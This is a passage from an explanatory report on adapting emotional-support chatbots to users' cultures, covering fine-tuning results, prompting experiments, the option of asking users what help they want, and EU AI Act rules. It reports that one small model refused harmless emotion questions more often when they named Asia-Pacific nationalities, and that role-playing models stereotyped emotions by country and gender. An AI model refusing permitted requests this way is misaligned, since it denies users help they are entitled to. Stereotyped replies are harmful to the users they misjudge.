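L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here x is the question, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

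GPT-4o scored the models' answers to 150 new questions about each culture, also from 1 to 10:

| Model | Chinese: before, after | Arabic: before, after | Japanese: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28, 7.61 | 4.61, 5.06 | 3.78, 3.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49, 6.89 | 5.33, 5.84 | 5.09, 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78, 4.88 | 3.30, 3.86 | 2.63, 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53, 3.61 | 2.11, 2.38 | 2.34, 2.35 |

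Tuning on the regional ratings improved every average score, and mostly worked better than tuning on larger sets of general-purpose ratings. GPT-4o's scores agreed closely with native annotators' scores (a correlation of 0.93). However, GPT-4o had also written some of the answers that the annotators rated, so the tuned models may have scored slightly higher because they learned to write like GPT-4o.

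Guo and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens models that already handle a culture well and does little for weak ones. Mistral fits this pattern, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and gained more than any other model. What a model learned in pre-training probably matters, but its initial score is a poor predictor of how much it will gain.

Llama did at least as well on Chinese culture when its training also covered other countries. It scored 4.87 after training only on questions about China, and 4.94 after training on the same number of questions split between China and other countries. This is more encouraging than the finding, mentioned earlier, that fine-tuning on one group's values shifted a model's answers for every other group. Knowledge of customs such as red envelopes may be easier to keep separate by culture than values are.

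The researchers excluded divisive subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated. This helps explain why their annotators agreed so closely (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement would be harder to reach on emotional support, because members of one culture often disagree about whether a hurt person needs sympathy or advice. Training on the answers with the highest and lowest average ratings would teach the model the majority's preferences, and users in the minority could be worse off than before.

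Even so, this kind of training has an advantage over ESConv's labels. Developers could show people two replies to a message like their own and ask which they would rather receive. The model would then learn what people seeking support prefer, instead of copying what supporters usually say.

### Telling the model about the user's culture

Prompting requires no training, so it is the method that most developers will try first. Liu and colleagues used CultureCare to compare four kinds of instruction with a baseline that told the model only to reply as a Reddit user:

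- In the role-play condition, the model answered as someone from the poster's culture.
- The guidelines came from a questionnaire for assessing how well counsellors work with clients from other cultures.
- The annotations were the notes that native annotators had made on that particular post, including its cultural signals.
- The combined prompt included all three.

OpenAI's o3-mini then scored each reply from 1 to 5. The cultural score covered knowledge of the culture and whether the reply considered the problem in its cultural and political context. These are the cultural scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

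| Prompt | Arabic | Chinese | German | Jewish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.98 | 3.41 | 2.67 | 3.89 | 3.24 |
| Role-play | 3.65 | 3.99 | 2.62 | 4.15 | 3.61 |
| Guidelines | 3.40 | 3.89 | 2.54 | 4.11 | 3.49 |
| Annotations | 3.52 | 3.60 | 2.66 | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Combined | 3.93 | 4.18 | 2.58 | 4.38 | 3.77 |

The combined prompt had the best average for all three models in the study. Liu and colleagues also report that role-play did worse than the guidelines or the annotations. That holds for Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but not for Llama's cultural scores, where role-play came second.

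Llama's German scores fell with every method, though by at most 0.13 points. Aya's rose from 2.54 to 3.44 on the same posts with the combined prompt, so German users can still be helped. The German posts may have given replies less opportunity to score well on culture, since their common themes included divorce, loneliness and money trouble, and a reply to someone who is lonely could be excellent without mentioning anything German.

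Two people from each culture also chose the best replies. For cultural awareness, they favoured the combined prompt in eight of the twelve pairings of model and culture, and the annotations alone in the other four. Role-play alone never came first for cultural awareness or emotional support. Among Llama's German replies, they ranked those written with the annotations highest for cultural awareness, although o3-mini had scored these no better than the baseline. The fall in the German scores may therefore reflect how o3-mini judged the replies more than their quality.

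The prompts that scored best all relied on notes that a member of the culture had written after reading the post. A live chatbot wouldn't have these notes, so its model would have to notice the cultural signals itself, which is the ability in question. The scores for the annotation and combined prompts therefore show what is possible with expert help, while the role-play and guideline scores are closer to what a developer could achieve today.

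Two psychologists assessed 200 replies, some by adapted models and some by Reddit users. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies did not add to the poster's distress, compared with 28% of the Reddit replies. They also rated 46% of the models' replies as strong examples for training therapists to work across cultures, and another 42% as usable after revision. This is good evidence that the adapted replies were safer than typical comments from strangers. But the psychologists didn't compare them with replies from unadapted models, so their ratings don't show that the cultural instructions helped. They also warned that a model might miss clinical warning signs, and the team advises against using the method without human checks.

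Role-play can also lead models to stereotype. *From Anger to Joy* had four models answer as people from 110 countries and asked what they would feel in 7,665 real events. The models assigned shame more often when answering as people from the Asia-Pacific region, and fear and joy more often when answering as Africans. For a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama-3.2-3B reported anxiety as an American and shame as a Chinese person, citing Confucian values. A judge scoring cultural awareness might reward that answer for showing knowledge of Chinese culture, even though many Chinese couples argue about houses without feeling shame.

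Although the models overused shame, they recognised it on average in only 34% of the events that Chinese participants had themselves described as shameful. Adding the person's gender made the models' answers more stereotyped. Accuracy rose for men's anger and disgust and for women's sadness and fear, but fell almost everywhere for joy and guilt.

Naming a country in the prompt can stop a model from answering. Llama-3.2-3B refused 6.0% of the prompts with an Asia-Pacific nationality, compared with 3.3% to 3.8% for other regions. Asked to respond as a North Korean, it declined to say how it would feel when a father returned home after a long illness. The other three models almost never refused, so this was probably a fault in one small model's safety training, but it would be a serious failure in a support system.

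*From Anger to Joy* shows that naming a nationality in the prompt brings out generalisations about a country. It can't show that this makes the models less accurate overall, because it doesn't report their accuracy when the prompt names no nationality. The CultureCare raters preferred replies based on details of the person's own situation. It is therefore probably safer to give the model what the user has said about their family, faith or workplace, and to leave out the country unless the user mentions it.

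### Asking the user

A system could also ask what kind of help the user wants. The woman whose manager gave her project away might choose to talk it over, hear some ideas or chat about something else, and she could change her mind at any time. Asking avoids guessing her preferences from her nationality, and it would work even if the emotion recogniser had missed her humiliation.

A developer could feed the user's choice into the planner without retraining it. Suppose the planner gives suggestions a probability of 0.5, reflection of feelings 0.3 and a question 0.2. If the user has asked to talk the problem over, the system could multiply the probability of suggestions by 0.2 and rescale all three to sum to 1. The probabilities become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, which makes reflection the most likely response instead of suggestions.

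CCBENCH, the health advice test described earlier, offers some indirect support for asking users about their norms, since stating those norms outright helped the models. But the models still ignored most of them, so a system that asks the right question may not act on the answer.

People may also not ask for what would help them most. The Japanese students described earlier valued emotional support but rarely requested it. Someone with that habit might select "ideas" from a menu because asking for comfort feels like an imposition. A menu may also seem cold to a person who has just described a loss. The system should probably reply briefly before asking, then treat the answer as a starting point.

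### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but its definition covers only systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which leaves out systems that use only text. AKOS's *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, a guidance page from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the example of software that infers a gamer's mood from a recording of their face.

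The Act bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover inference from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. However, Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that the guidelines count keystrokes as biometric data. An employer's wellbeing chatbot could therefore infer sadness from an employee's words without breaking the ban, but not from her typing rhythm.

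Outside workplaces and schools, biometric emotion recognition is legal but regulated, so a call centre may, for example, track customers' emotions from their voices. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use such systems have had to inform people by the time they first encounter one, as Addleshaw Goddard notes. The systems also count as high-risk, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for that category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Because these rules use the same definition, a support system that reads only text presumably falls outside them too. If it is sold as a medical device, it could still be covered by separate high-risk rules for regulated products, which apply from August 2028.

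Recital 44, in the introductory text of the EU AI Act, cites differences in how people express emotions across cultures and situations as one reason for concern about emotion recognition. That reason applies to written messages as much as to faces and voices, but the Act's restrictions on emotion recognition don't cover written messages.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made it easier to look for bias. Data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act's exception for finding and correcting bias previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. They must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough, and they must delete the sensitive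 data promptly.

A company could use this exception to compare how its chatbot treats users of different ethnic origins. The exception covers only bias likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Badly timed advice might not meet that test in a shopping assistant, but it could in a system for people with depression. As Orrick points out, however, the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to check for bias.
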